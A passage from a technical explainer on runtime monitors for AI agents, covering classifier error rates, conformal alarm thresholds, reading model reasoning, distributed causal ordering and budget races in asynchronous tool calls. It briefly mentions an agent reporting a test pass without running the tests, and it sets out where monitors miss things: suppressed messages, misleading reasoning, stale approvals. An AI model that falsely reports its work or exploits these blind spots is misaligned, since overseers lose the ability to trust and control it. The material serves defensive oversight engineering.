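After 1,000 messages, the rule has stopped working in 63% of sessions without raising an alarm. Putting a time limit on approvals also limits the damage from a labelling error. If an approval counts for only the current message and the next three, the probability that an invented approval is active at any moment is about 0.4%.

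The same formula gives the share of runs with at least one false alarm. If a rule fires wrongly on 0.1% of events, 63% of runs with 1,000 events contain a false alarm. Reducing this share to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.001% per event, or one in 100,000. Testing such a low rate directly takes a very large number of labelled events.

The chance of missing an alarm also grows with the number of facts the alarm requires. Suppose an alarm requires two facts, that the agent read a confidential file and that a later message reveals its contents. If the classifier recognises each fact 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it recognises both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. With three facts the figure is 73%.

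A false violation can also disable a monitor that keeps its alarm on. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a version that restarts after each final verdict. Restarting lets the monitor count violations in the rest of the run, but, like any reset, it can erase a valid approval.

### What if the errors are not independent?

Classifier errors usually have common causes, so they cluster. A classifier that misreads legal language will make many mistakes in a conversation about contracts and few in one about recipes. If the average error rate stays at 0.1%, this clustering reduces the number of runs with a false alarm. With 1,000 events per run, every run is affected if each contains exactly one false alarm, but only 0.1% of runs are affected if the classifier is wrong about every event in one run out of 1,000 and nowhere else. The same average error rate is therefore compatible with false alarms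 in anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of runs.

The range is much smaller for the two facts that the classifier recognises 90% of the time each. It catches both in between 80% and 90% of cases, with 90% reached if it always misses them together.

Dependence between classifiers' errors is most harmful when engineers rely on a second classifier as a backup. If two classifiers each miss 10% of secrets independently, only 1% get past both. But if they make the same mistakes, 10% still get through. Two copies of one language model make nearly the same mistakes, as would two copies of a learned controller in a Simplex system. Classifiers trained on different data may do better, but engineers have to measure how often both fail on the same examples.

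The calculations also assume that nobody selects the inputs. A test on ordinary messages gives little information about messages meant to mislead the agent.

### Calibrated scores and probabilistic verdicts

Most classifiers calculate a score before they output yes or no, and a monitor can use that score. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the messages with a score of 0.9 reveal a secret. A calibrated classifier can still be useless for telling which messages reveal a secret. If 1% of all messages do, a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated.

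With calibrated scores, the monitor can give the probability of a violation instead of a plain "violated", which would hide the uncertainty. Suppose a report reveals a secret with probability 0.9, and an approval exists with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Without that assumption, it lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The software might then block the report, ask a person or let it through, depending on how harmful each mistake would be.

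The probabilities in predictive monitoring, including the one ProbGuard calculates, express uncertainty about what the agent will do next. They don't include the chance that the labeller has mislabelled the current situation. Alamdari and colleagues let the model write several possible continuations and calculate the share that lead to a violation within the next three steps. If the share is too high, the software intervenes, for example by generating five outputs and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations. For every combination of model and environment that they tested, at least one type of intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

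Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, and it works for any score. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treat it as a borderline case of such methods. Engineers can apply it to whole runs:

1. Collect n harmless runs that are typical of later use.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n values and choose a permitted false-alarm rate α.
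4. Use the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds it.

With 999 runs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest value. If a new harmless run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold.

Calibrating on the highest score of each run keeps false alarms from accumulating over 1,000 events, even if errors within a run are not independent. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and a new model, new tools or different users may end it without any visible sign.

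In principle, 99 harmless runs are enough to limit the false-alarm rate to 1%, if the threshold is the highest of the 99 values. But that 1% is an average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have collected. For any one set, there is about a 14% chance that the real false-alarm rate is above 2%.

The guarantee also does not cover how many harmful runs the monitor detects. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that CRC Monitor, which calibrates its threshold to a limit set by the user, detected 32% of a collection of harmful conversations, while a competing method, e-valuator, detected 54%. CRC Monitor raised its alarms earlier, after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for e-valuator. The two averages may cover different conversations, since each can include only those its method detected.

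CRC Monitor suggests running a score that takes little compute continuously and calling a more compute-intensive checker only when the score is high. This saves computation, but the checker never receives the conversations that the score missed. If the first stage detects 32%, the two stages together can't detect more.

If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that detects 32% of harmful runs and has a 1% false-alarm rate still raises about 31 false alarms for every harmful run it catches. At the same rate of harmful runs, the general rules on AgentDojo raise over 400.

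Engineers might want the monitor to check its own false-alarm rate during operation. According to Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, ordinary past-time temporal logic cannot express a limit on that rate. Checking a formula in this logic takes only a fixed number of bits of memory, whereas calculating a rate requires counts that can grow indefinitely. An observer with integer counters can calculate the rate, but only if somebody reviews the alarms and reports which were false.

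### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write a chain of reasoning before they answer or call a tool. A monitor can treat this text as one more stream. The definitions of Alamdari and colleagues allow this, since each sentence may count as a separate output with an empty input. The labeller then processes one sentence at a time, and the temporal monitor takes a step after each.

Reasoning has two advantages over tool calls as evidence. It comes earlier, so a monitor may notice that an agent intends to delete a backup before the agent requests the deletion. It can also reveal why an agent makes a call, which the call itself may not show. For example, an agent may make the same call to delete a file because the user asked it to or because the file was in the way of a test. Alamdari and colleagues cite research on monitoring reasoning because it may reveal misbehaviour that is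 not apparent from the actions.

However, a written claim of approval still doesn't count as an approval. If the model writes "nobody has approved this, but I will go ahead", on the other hand, there is good reason to hold the next call. This suggests an asymmetric rule:

```
permit   if   the recorded events permit the call
              and the reasoning raises no suspicion
```

The model's reasoning can then give the monitor another reason to stop the agent, but it can never replace a missing approval. If the reasoning is incomplete or misleading, the monitor loses these extra warnings, but its checks on recorded events still work. The labeller's errors still matter because a long chain of reasoning contains many sentences, and each could cause a false alarm.

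In temporal logic, "monitorability" concerns whether a formula can still receive a final verdict. AI researchers also use the word for how reliably a model's reasoning text supports oversight, which can change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of its model GPT-6 Astra had fallen. A detection rate measured on an older model's reasoning therefore does not carry over to its successor, and engineers have to repeat the test and reset the alarm threshold whenever the model changes.

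## What does a verdict mean when there is no common clock?

Even with perfect labels, a monitor may not know which of two events came first. Suppose an approval service runs on one machine and a file server on another, and the rule is that the file server deletes nothing after a person has revoked the approval. The approval service records a revocation and the file server deletes a folder, with no message between the two machines in the meantime. Two logs fit these facts:

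```
approval, revocation, deletion      violates the rule
approval, deletion, revocation      satisfies the rule
```

Both logs contain the same events and agree with what each machine recorded. A synchronous program would settle the question by assigning each event to a tick. Without ticks, a central monitor can process events in the order they arrive, but then its verdict depends on network delays.

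### Causal order and vector clocks

Causal order leaves such pairs of events unordered. An event e precedes an event f in this order if one of three conditions holds:

- e and f happened on the same machine, and e happened earlier;
- e is the sending of a message, and f is its receipt;
- a chain of such steps leads from e to f.

Two events are concurrent if neither precedes the other. The revocation and the deletion are concurrent because no chain of messages connects them.

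Machines can work out this order without synchronized clocks by using vector clocks. Each machine keeps one counter for every machine in the system, including itself, and adds one to its own counter at each event. It attaches all its counters to every message it sends. The receiver compares each counter in the message with its own copy, keeps the larger value, and then adds one to the counter for itself.

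| Event | Counter for the approval service | Counter for the file server |
|---|---|---|
| approval service sends the approval | 1 | 0 |
| file server receives the approval | 1 | 1 |
| file server deletes the folder | 1 | 2 |
| approval service records the revocation | 2 | 0 |

The counters give the number of events on each machine that could have influenced this one, including the event itself. Comparing them gives the causal order:

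```
e precedes f   if every counter of e is at most the same counter of f,
                  and at least one is smaller
```

The approval (1, 0) therefore precedes the deletion (1, 2). The revocation (2, 0) and the deletion (1, 2) are concurrent, since each has one counter larger than the other's. If a notice of the revocation had reached the file server before the deletion, the deletion would have the counters (2, 3), and every possible log would violate the rule.

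A monitor that uses only causal order can find that all possible orders of events violate the rule, that none do, or that only some do. The last result differs from the "not yet known" verdict in LTL3 because no later message can change the causal order of two past events.

Physical timestamps sometimes supply the missing information. If the two clocks never differ by more than 5 milliseconds, the monitor can determine which event came first when the timestamps are 20 milliseconds apart, but not when they are 2 milliseconds apart. Even when the order is certain, it doesn't show that notice of the revocation could have reached the file server in time.

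### How many orders are possible?

Suppose each machine records ten events and they exchange no messages. The number of possible logs, or interleavings, is the number of ways to choose which 10 of the 20 places belong to the first machine:

```
20! / (10! · 10!) = 184,756
```

A monitor doesn't have to try every ordering of the events, because it can work through the consistent global states instead. A consistent global state specifies how many events each machine has completed, with every received message already sent. If two machines have 10 events each, each can have completed between 0 and 10 of them, so there are at most 11 × 11 = 121 such states.

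For each state, the monitor can store every memory value an observer could have on reaching it. The observer for the revocation rule records whether a revocation has occurred and whether the alarm has gone off, so it has at most four possible memory values. The monitor therefore needs at most 4 × 121 = 484 entries to determine whether all, some or none of the 184,756 logs violate the rule.

Messages further reduce the number of interleavings and states. If one machine's fifth event sends a message that the other's fifth event receives, 92,378 interleavings and 91 states remain. Adding machines increases both numbers. With ten events each and no messages, three machines have about 5.6 trillion interleavings and 1,331 states, and ten machines have about 26 billion states.

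### Events that arrive late

Many monitors avoid this growth by relying on timestamps, but messages may still arrive in a different order from the events they describe. A simple remedy is to collect and sort the messages before checking the rule, but Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019) object in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* that this can delay an alarm even when the collected messages already prove a violation.

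In one example rule, a customer who transfers more than $2,000 may not make another transfer for three days. Suppose a customer transfers $3,000 on Monday and $50 on Tuesday, and Tuesday's message arrives first. The monitor can't report a violation yet. Once Monday's message arrives, it can, whatever else happened between the two transfers. A monitor that sorts messages by time before checking them might still be waiting for other messages from Monday.

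The monitor of Basin and colleagues represents missing information as gaps in time. At the start, one gap covers the whole timeline. Each message fills in one moment and splits the gap around it. If two events from the same source have consecutive sequence numbers, no event from that source is missing between them. When there is only one source, the monitor can then close the gap between those events. Parts of the rule that depend on a gap have the value "unknown", and the monitor combines these values using Kleene's three-valued logic. Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap never reverses a definite verdict. They also show that if all messages eventually arrive, the monitor eventually reports the violations and satisfactions.

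A prototype was tested on a desktop computer with artificial bank logs, each covering 60 seconds and about 6,000 events. For the simplest rule that compares data values, it processed a log in less than one second when events arrived in order and in around two seconds when delays varied strongly. For two rules with longer time windows, the running time rose rapidly as events arrived further out of order, and memory use could reach almost 1 GB. MonPoly, which requires events in order, was up to a thousand times faster on comparable rules. An agent that makes a few tool calls a minute produces far fewer events than the hundreds to thousands per second that the prototype can handle.

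The guarantee applies to the order of the timestamps. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that clocks have limited accuracy, so a verdict may hold only for the timestamps the monitor received. If the approval service's clock runs 5 milliseconds fast, the monitor may place the revocation after the deletion and report no violation, even though the revocation came first.

### Streams that do not tick together

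Sensors and services produce values at different rates. LOLA assumes that every stream has a value at every tick, while the later languages TeSSLa and RTLola do not.

In TeSSLa, every event has a timestamp, and each stream has a progress time up to which its contents are known. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) gives the stream the value "?" after that time, which keeps an event that hasn't arrived distinct from one that didn't happen. The operators `time` and `last` make it easy to measure the age of an approval in seconds:

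```
age = time(deletion) − last(time(approval), deletion)
```

At each deletion, `last` supplies the timestamp of the latest earlier approval. An approval therefore gets older overnight even if the agent is idle.

RTLola has engineers state when each output needs a new value. Kohn, Correnson and colleagues (2025), in *Pacing Types*, call these statements pacing annotations and explain them with a monitor that warns if a battery gets hotter than 50 degrees while charging. Suppose battery readings arrive at times 1, 3 and 5, and temperature readings at times 2, 3 and 4:

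| When the warning needs a value | Values it uses | Times of the check |
|---|---|---|
| both readings arrive together | both current values | 3 |
| a battery reading arrives | current battery value, latest temperature | 1, 3, 5 |
| either reading arrives | latest values of both | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

To use the latest value, the engineer writes a "hold" access, which returns a default if no value has arrived yet. A direct access requires a value at the same moment, which can make a monitor fail:

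```
output x @b := b
output y @a := x
```

Here `y` needs a value whenever input `a` arrives, and it reads the current value of `x`. But `x` has a value only when input `b` arrives. If `a` arrives alone, the monitor must calculate `y` from a value that doesn't exist.

The type system of Kohn and colleagues rejects this program before it runs. For every direct access it checks a condition on the two annotations:

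```
whenever the reading stream must have a value,
    the stream it reads must have one too
```

If one stream reads another, its annotation must imply the other stream's annotation. The annotation `a` doesn't imply `b`, but `a & b` does, so the program passes the check if `y` needs a value only when both inputs arrive. Kohn and colleagues prove for a core version of RTLola that every program that passes this check can compute its outputs for all possible inputs.

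An engineer can also repair the program with a hold access, but then `y` may keep using an old value of `x` after `b` has stopped arriving. If `x` is the status of an approval, a broken connection to the approval service could leave `x` at "approved" indefinitely. The type system guarantees that a value exists but does not guarantee that it is recent. It also does not recover the true order of events, because an RTLola monitor reacts to inputs as they arrive.

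### Rebuilding ticks over a network

If a network delivers every message within a known time and the clocks stay close together, engineers can recreate ticks. *Systematic Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Time-Triggered Algorithms* (Rushby, 1999) divides time into rounds. In the first phase of each round, the processors exchange messages. In the second, each processor calculates its next state from the messages it received. Every processor starts these phases at fixed times on its own clock.

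Let Σ be the largest difference between two clocks, δ the longest message delay, and ρ the largest rate at which a clock drifts. If processors send their messages D after the start of a round and begin calculating P after the start, two conditions have to hold:

```
D ≥ Σ
P > D + Σ + (1 + ρ)·δ
```

The first condition ensures that a message from a processor with a fast clock doesn't arrive before its receiver has started the round. The second leaves enough time for the slowest message to reach a receiver with a fast clock. With clocks within 1 millisecond of each other and delays of up to 10 milliseconds, processors can send after 1 millisecond and start calculating just after 12.

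Rushby proves that the processors then start each round in the same states as in an ideal system that runs in lockstep. The proof goes round by round. If the states agree at the start of a round, the processors send the same messages as in the ideal system and every message arrives in the right phase, so the states also agree at the start of the next round. In less than a day, Rushby also formalised the model and checked the proof with PVS, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

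A related design pattern is PALS, short for "physically asynchronous, logically synchronous". Engineers design and verify the system as if all its parts ticked together, and a software layer between the parts and the network maintains the ticks. With either method, an observer can work much as it does in Lustre. A revocation notice sent in one round reaches the file server before the server calculates its next state. If no notice has arrived by then and nothing has failed, the approval service didn't send one.

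Rushby says the Boeing 777's information management system and Japan's Shinkansen trains use time-triggered designs. Their engineers control the hardware and can enforce the limits on delays. But an AI agent may take two seconds or two minutes to reply, so a round long enough for the slowest reply would make all the other agents wait. A shorter time limit doesn't solve the problem because, as Rushby points out, timeouts do not make an asynchronous system synchronous. The reply may still arrive after the timeout.

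### What a monitor cannot know by a deadline

Without a limit on delays, a monitor that has to answer by a deadline sometimes has to answer "unknown". Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove this for violations that only events from at least two machines can establish. They assume an attacker who can delay or suppress messages but can't forge them. Three properties would be desirable in a monitor:

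- it is sound, meaning that it neither clears a run that contains a violation nor reports a violation that didn't happen;
- it is decisive, meaning that it never answers "unknown";
- it is available, meaning that it answers by every deadline.

No monitor can have all three. Suppose the file server deletes a folder and the monitor learns of it. In one execution, the approval service had already revoked the approval, but the attacker kept the revocation message from reaching the monitor. In another, the approval was never revoked. The monitor has the same information in both executions, so it must give the same verdict. "Violated" is wrong in the second execution, and "no violation" is wrong in the first.

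Sequence numbers and regular status messages limit how often the monitor has to return "unknown". If messages 5 and 7 arrive from a machine without message 6, the monitor can detect that one is missing. This doesn't work when the machine's last message is lost, because no higher number follows it, so each machine also regularly reports its highest sequence number so far and the current time. The monitor can then give a verdict up to a stated time, such as "no violation up to 12:00:03", once it has received every message the machines sent up to that time. If a machine stops sending messages, the stated time stops advancing, and the monitor eventually returns "unknown".

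Kekatos and colleagues tested this on the monitors of a four-vehicle surveillance swarm planned by a language model. The tests contained nine violations, some with suppressed messages or a jammed vehicle. Checking each vehicle separately wrongly cleared all nine, because each vehicle obeyed the rules on its own. A central monitor that didn't track missing messages cleared three, and the new protocol cleared none.

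In a comparison of what vehicles should report, the status messages took up 24 of 364 bytes per vehicle per time window. With them, the monitor gave no false all-clears but returned "unknown" at 26 of 69 checks. Without them, it gave 25 false all-clears in 72 checks and never returned "unknown". These rates don't carry over to other systems because the comparison used simulated message delivery and a few chosen faults. The method also relies on each machine reporting its own events honestly.

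A verdict about a group of agents can also be uncertain because agents join and leave. If an agent stops reporting, it may have finished its work or an attacker may have silenced it. Kekatos and colleagues prove that even a perfect test of which machines are reachable doesn't distinguish the two cases. An agent therefore has to report its departure as a numbered event, like any other.

Distributing the monitor over several machines creates further limits. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes monitors that each observe some of the events and may crash, leaving the survivors to reach a verdict. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025) cites work in which Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers proved a lower bound on the number of different opinions such monitors need.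 For some properties, "yes" and "no" are not enough, and the monitors also need answers that express uncertainty. Adding monitors protects against the loss of one but doesn't remove this need.

### A merge that depends on other agents

An agent often has to act before anyone can reconstruct the full order of events. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) therefore defines rules by what the deciding agent could know at that moment. The logic is part of ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer writes the whole workflow once and the software derives a program for each agent. Each decision belongs to one agent, which evaluates the decision's condition.

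In the main example, four agents review a change to a program. An Orchestrator sends the change to a TestRunner and a Security agent, which work in parallel. It also sends a merge proposal to a Committer, which decides whether the change may become part of the program. The reviewers may correct themselves, for example if the required tests pass and a later test fails. In slightly simplified notation, the Committer may merge if all four of these conditions hold:

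```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
@Security.candidate   = candidate
@TestRunner((status ≠ failed   and status ≠ pending) since status = passed)
@Security((status ≠ critical and status ≠ pending) since status = cleared)
```

The operator `@` refers to another agent's latest event that causally precedes the decision. `@TestRunner.candidate` reads a variable at that event, here the version that the TestRunner was testing. `@TestRunner(...)` evaluates a whole formula at that event, using the TestRunner's own history. If no TestRunner event causally precedes the decision, the condition is false and the Committer can't merge.

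The first two conditions prevent the Committer from using a test result for an older version. The others require a pass or clearance that nothing visible has since cancelled. A reviewer sets its status to "pending" in the same step in which it starts on a new version, so an earlier pass can't count for the new version.

Suppose the TestRunner goes through four statuses, and the Committer decides after news of the first two has arrived:

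| TestRunner's status | Test condition at that point | Known to the Committer |
|---|---|---|
| pending | false | yes |
| passed | true | yes |
| checking | true | no |
| failed | false | no |

The latest status visible to the Committer is "passed", so it may merge, although the TestRunner has already found a failure.

The "since" has to be inside the `@` operator. Outside, the formula would follow the Committer's history instead of the TestRunner's. Bollig had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a similar condition three times from a short description. One run made this mistake at first, and the model's own tests exposed it. All three final versions gave the right result for all 27 possible histories of three status updates. This small test didn't include the check that a result belongs to the right version.

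### Monitor state that travels with the messages

Each agent's monitor keeps a vector clock, a table of truth values and a table of variables. The first table holds the truth value of each part of each condition, and the second holds the value of each variable that the conditions read remotely. Both tables record these values for every agent with a visible event, as of that agent's latest one. Every message carries a copy of the clock and both tables, so the Committer doesn't need the TestRunner's full history.

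When a message arrives, the receiver compares its counter for each agent with the one in the message. Suppose the Committer has information about five TestRunner events, and a message from the Orchestrator has information about seven. The Committer then replaces its TestRunner entries with those from the message. If a delayed message with information about only three events arrives later, the Committer keeps its current entries. Updates can therefore pass through other agents and arrive out of order without an older status replacing a newer one.

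After this update, the receiver adds one to its own counter and evaluates the formulas for the new event. It evaluates "since" with the same equation that a Lustre observer uses. The TestRunner calculates its "since" condition from its own events, and the Committer reads the result from its table.

Bollig proves that the calculated value is always correct with respect to causal order. For every execution, every event e and every monitored formula φ:

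```
the monitor calculates "true" for φ at e
    if and only if
φ holds at e, given the events that causally precede e
```

The proof goes through the events in an order that respects causality and shows that each counter equals the number of that agent's visible events. The main step is the receipt of a message. For each agent, the receiver and the sender each have a record of that agent's first few events. Their combined record is the longer of the two sequences, so taking the larger counter and its entries gives the right result.

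Bollig also had the proof checked by Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The check covers the definition of the logic, the monitor's update and the theorem. It doesn't cover the running program's finite tables, true-or-false calculations or memory limits, so the Python code could still contain mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the monitor's data arrives unchanged after the sender attaches it to a message. An agent that reports a pass without running the tests can still mislead a correct monitor.

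The measured overhead is low for the code review and rises with the number of agents and conditions. Each condition in the table is one comparison with another agent's variable.

| Workflow | Time to process a received message | Monitor data per message |
|---|---|---|
| code review, 4 agents | 0.072 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 2 agents, 16 conditions | 0.154 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 32 agents, 16 conditions | 0.557 ms | 17.0 KB |
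| 8 agents, 64 conditions | 0.764 ms | 14.1 KB |
| 8 agents, 128 conditions on 128 variables | 2.903 ms | 58.0 KB |

The times exclude encoding and sending the data. In a large workflow, the amount of data may matter more than the time, since every message carries the tables, even if its own content is a single word. The evaluation, which Bollig calls preliminary, doesn't measure how often agents in real workflows act on outdated information.

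### Should the merge have gone ahead?

Bollig notes that a monitor with a log ordered by sending time would detect the failure and block the merge. The Committer has no such log and can't distinguish a failure message still in transit from no failure. Any rule that lets it merge immediately when there is no failure must therefore also let it merge when a failure message is in transit. The guard's answer is the best available to an agent that has to decide now, using only the messages that have arrived.

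The theorem shows that the guard correctly reports what the Committer could know. It doesn't show that the merge was safe, or that the guard correctly answers the question most people would ask, which is whether the change had passed its tests. A missing report of a pass blocks the merge, but a missing report of a failure doesn't. Unlike the monitor of Kekatos and colleagues, the guard also has no "unknown" value for a reviewer whose latest report may be out of date.

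A designer can improve the answer by changing which messages the agents exchange. Before merging, the Committer could ask the TestRunner for its current status and wait for the reply. Everything that happened at the TestRunner before it replied, including the failure in the example, would then causally precede the decision. This adds one exchange of messages, and the merge has to wait if the TestRunner has crashed. The TestRunner could still find a failure after replying. To rule this out, the guard would have to require a final status that the TestRunner sets only when all tests are complete.

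The extra wait is often unnecessary for a merge, because a developer can usually undo the merge. The test might also have failed a second after the merge, which no guard could have prevented. Waiting is much easier to justify for the revoked approval, because a deletion may be permanent and the person who revoked the approval expects it to no longer apply. The approval service could show the revocation as "requested" until the file server confirms that it has received the notice, and then as "in force". Any deletion after the notice arrived would causally follow the revocation, so it would violate the rule in every possible log.

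## Can a monitor still prevent harm when tool calls run asynchronously?

A gate on a single machine, with one clock and a complete log, can still let an agent break a rule if the agent starts a second tool call before the first has finished. Suppose an agent may spend at most 100 and requests two overlapping transfers of 60. The gate adds each one to the total of completed transfers, which is still 0, and allows both, so the agent spends 120. Agent software now offers several ways to overlap tool calls to reduce waiting time.

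### How calls come to overlap

In the ordinary loop, the model waits for each call's result before it continues. With parallel calling, it writes several calls in one response and waits for all the results. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) criticises parallel-calling interfaces as vague. Some model providers encourage developers to run the calls simultaneously but don't specify what happens if two calls conflict or only some succeed. Others use example code that implies the calls run in order, but don't state this explicitly.

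AsyncFC, a system built by Feng and colleagues, lets the model continue before its tool calls return results. It answers each call immediately with a placeholder called a future, such as `f7`, which the model can pass to later calls as if it were the result. When the real result arrives, the software adds it to the conversation between two of the model's turns. The model can also call a function that waits for the result. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, AsyncFC made an agent 1.4 times as fast and preserved its accuracy.

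A gate can't compare a transfer amount with a spending limit while the amount is still a future such as `f7`, so it has to wait for the actual amount and check the call just before the function runs. Because the conversation shows a call as answered while its function is still running, a monitor also has to track completions through the software that runs the functions.

MCP has a similar mechanism for slow tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server may answer a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result if the client has declared support for tasks. The client then checks the task's status at intervals until the task is completed, failed or cancelled. Vaswani (2026) explains in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* that tasks were experimental in the November 2025 version of the protocol and became an official extension in the July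 2026 version. A monitor that treats the identifier as the result would record a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet. The "completed" status also covers tools that finished by returning an error, so it doesn't always mean the call succeeded.

Some agents also reason while new input arrives. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents AsyncLLM, which runs several copies of a model that share memory. In one example, one copy works on a problem while another reads its unfinished reasoning and summarises it for the user. With AsyncLLM, existing Qwen models could watch video streams, play video games and monitor computer systems without special training. They could also define new parallel processes, but not yet reliably. While a gate holds one tool call for review, such an agent can still receive new information and request other calls.

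### Do agents wait for the results they need?

The software would have less to enforce if agents reliably waited for a result before making a call that depended on it. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 712 problems that each combined two or three independent tasks. Every tool call returned its result after a delay. The agent could work on one task while waiting for a result from another, but it had to make the calls within each task in order.

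The best of the 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed all the tasks correctly in only 38.06% of the problems, compared with 32.44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.32% for GPT-5. Shi and colleagues found that models did clearly worse than when results returned immediately, especially when they continued a task before the result they needed had arrived. Weaker models also neglected tasks or confused tools.

The scores are low partly because the test is strict. GPT-4.1 completed 67.14% of the individual tasks. If its failures were independent, it would complete both tasks in about 45% of pairs and all three in about 30% of triples, so a score of 38% is unsurprising. The test also requires the agent's calls to match a reference sequence. GPT-4.1 left every task's environment in the correct final state in 64.89% of problems but matched all the sequences in only 39.04%. Some of the sequences that didn't match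 may have been harmless. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may keep track of pending calls better. Still, the results are a good reason to let the software enforce the order of dependent calls.

### Reserving the money during the check

In the example of the two transfers, every individual check is correct:

| Event | Completed total | Gate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| agent requests transfer A of 60 | 0 | permit, because 0 + 60 ≤ 100 |
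| agent requests transfer B of 60 | 0 | permit, because 0 + 60 ≤ 100 |
| A completes | 60 | – |
| B completes | 120 | – |

The gate breaks one of Ferrando's conditions for prevention, that checks and effects happen one at a time. Ferrando adds that putting the events into a reliable order doesn't repair this. The log above is already in order. The gate's mistake is to ignore money that it has released but the bank hasn't yet paid out. To correct this, the gate can reserve the amount in the same indivisible step as the check:

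```
in one step that no other check can interrupt:
    if   spent + reserved + amount ≤ 100
    then reserved = reserved + amount, and permit the transfer
    else refuse the transfer
```

Transfer A now raises the reserved amount to 60. Transfer B fails the test because 0 + 60 + 60 is more than 100. When A completes, the gate moves its 60 from "reserved" to "spent".

The sum of the two amounts can never exceed 100, because it grows only when a transfer passes the test. It stays the same when a transfer completes and shrinks when the gate ends a reservation. This holds however the calls overlap, as long as every transfer goes through the gate and none exceeds its reservation.

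Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the race with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units. Each agent checked the budget, called a language model and then recorded the units used. A call used 23 units, but the program allowed for 31 to be safe. In all 30 trials, every agent passed the check before any had recorded its use, and together they used 69 units. When agents reserved units in the same step as the check, no trial exceeded the budget. The program and model behaved almost identically each time, so the results are strong evidence for the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice. Khan also found the pattern in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget overruns compiled from public reports.

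The repair can block calls that the budget would have covered. Only one agent in each trial made its call, because two reservations of 31 exceed the budget of 60, although two calls would have cost only 46. Khan's standard estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds about one to two seconds per call. For models that reason before answering, even a generous estimate may be too low, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

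An alternative is to divide the budget beforehand. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that delegates work transfers part of its budget to the other agent, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version of the software let an agent increase its own budget by giving away a negative amount. Khan's version uses the Rust programming language, whose compiler rejects a program that uses a budget after dividing it. Programmers therefore can't forget this safeguard, whereas they can forget to use an ordinary lock. But each agent's share may be too small for a transfer that the whole budget could cover. If two agents have 50 each, both must refuse a transfer of 60.

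### When the outcome of the first transfer is unknown

Once the gate has reserved 60 for transfer A, what it does with the reservation should depend on what happened to A:

| What happens to A | Spent on A | What the gate does with the reservation | Available for other transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bank confirms the transfer | 60 | counts it as spent | 40 |
| the bank rejects the transfer | 0 | ends it | 100 |
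| the request never left the machine | 0 | ends it | 100 |
| no answer arrives in time | 0 or 60 | keeps it | 40 |
| the agent cancels and gets only an acknowledgement | 0 or 60 | keeps it | 40 |

The bank may have carried out transfer A even if the call timed out. If it did, and the gate ends the reservation after the timeout and then permits transfer B, the agent spends 120 in total. If the gate keeps the reservation, the agent stays within the limit but may have to leave money unused. Three unanswered transfers of 30 would tie up 90 even if the bank had made none of them.

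Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that handles these cases explicitly. It reserves resources such as tokens and bytes, but the same steps would work for money:

1. Work out exactly what the call would do, and reject it if it can't fit within the limits.
2. In one database transaction, check the permissions again, reserve the resources and record the intended call.
3. Check everything that may have changed, then send the call.
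4. Classify the outcome as successful, failed or unknown.
5. Settle the reservation.

Two transfers of 60 would both pass step 1, since it reserves nothing, but the reservation in step 2 stops the second transfer. The runtime stores the reservation on disk before sending the call, because otherwise a crash while the bank was still processing the transfer would erase it.

After a restart, the runtime ends a reservation only if it has proof that the call never started. Zhang says a missing response, a timeout or a crashed process doesn't count as proof. If the outcome stays unknown, the runtime charges the maximum reserved amount and doesn't repeat the call. If the service keeps receipts, they can resolve the uncertainty, provided the developer has written code to look them up. Zhang claims only that every call passes the required checks, not that each effect happens exactly once.

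Cancelling an MCP task also leaves its outcome uncertain, because the server has to acknowledge the request but may still complete the task. The protocol allows the client to delete all its records of the task as soon as it has sent the request, but a gate that did so would lose the reservation and the identifier it needs to find out what happened. A task also has a time limit, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it, but the failed status alone doesn't prove that no money moved.

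An agent may respond to a timeout by retrying, which could make the same transfer twice. Idempotent calls prevent this because repeating one has no further effect. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each call that changes something carries a key computed from selected arguments. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the default period, the tool returns the first result without running again. The service has to support this and store the keys, and a retry after the period ends counts as a new call. If the key contains only the payee and the amount, the tool would treat two genuine invoices of 60 from one supplier as a single payment. Including the invoice number in the key would distinguish them.

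Idempotency doesn't solve the original race, because transfers A and B are different payments with different keys.

### Running conflicting calls one after another

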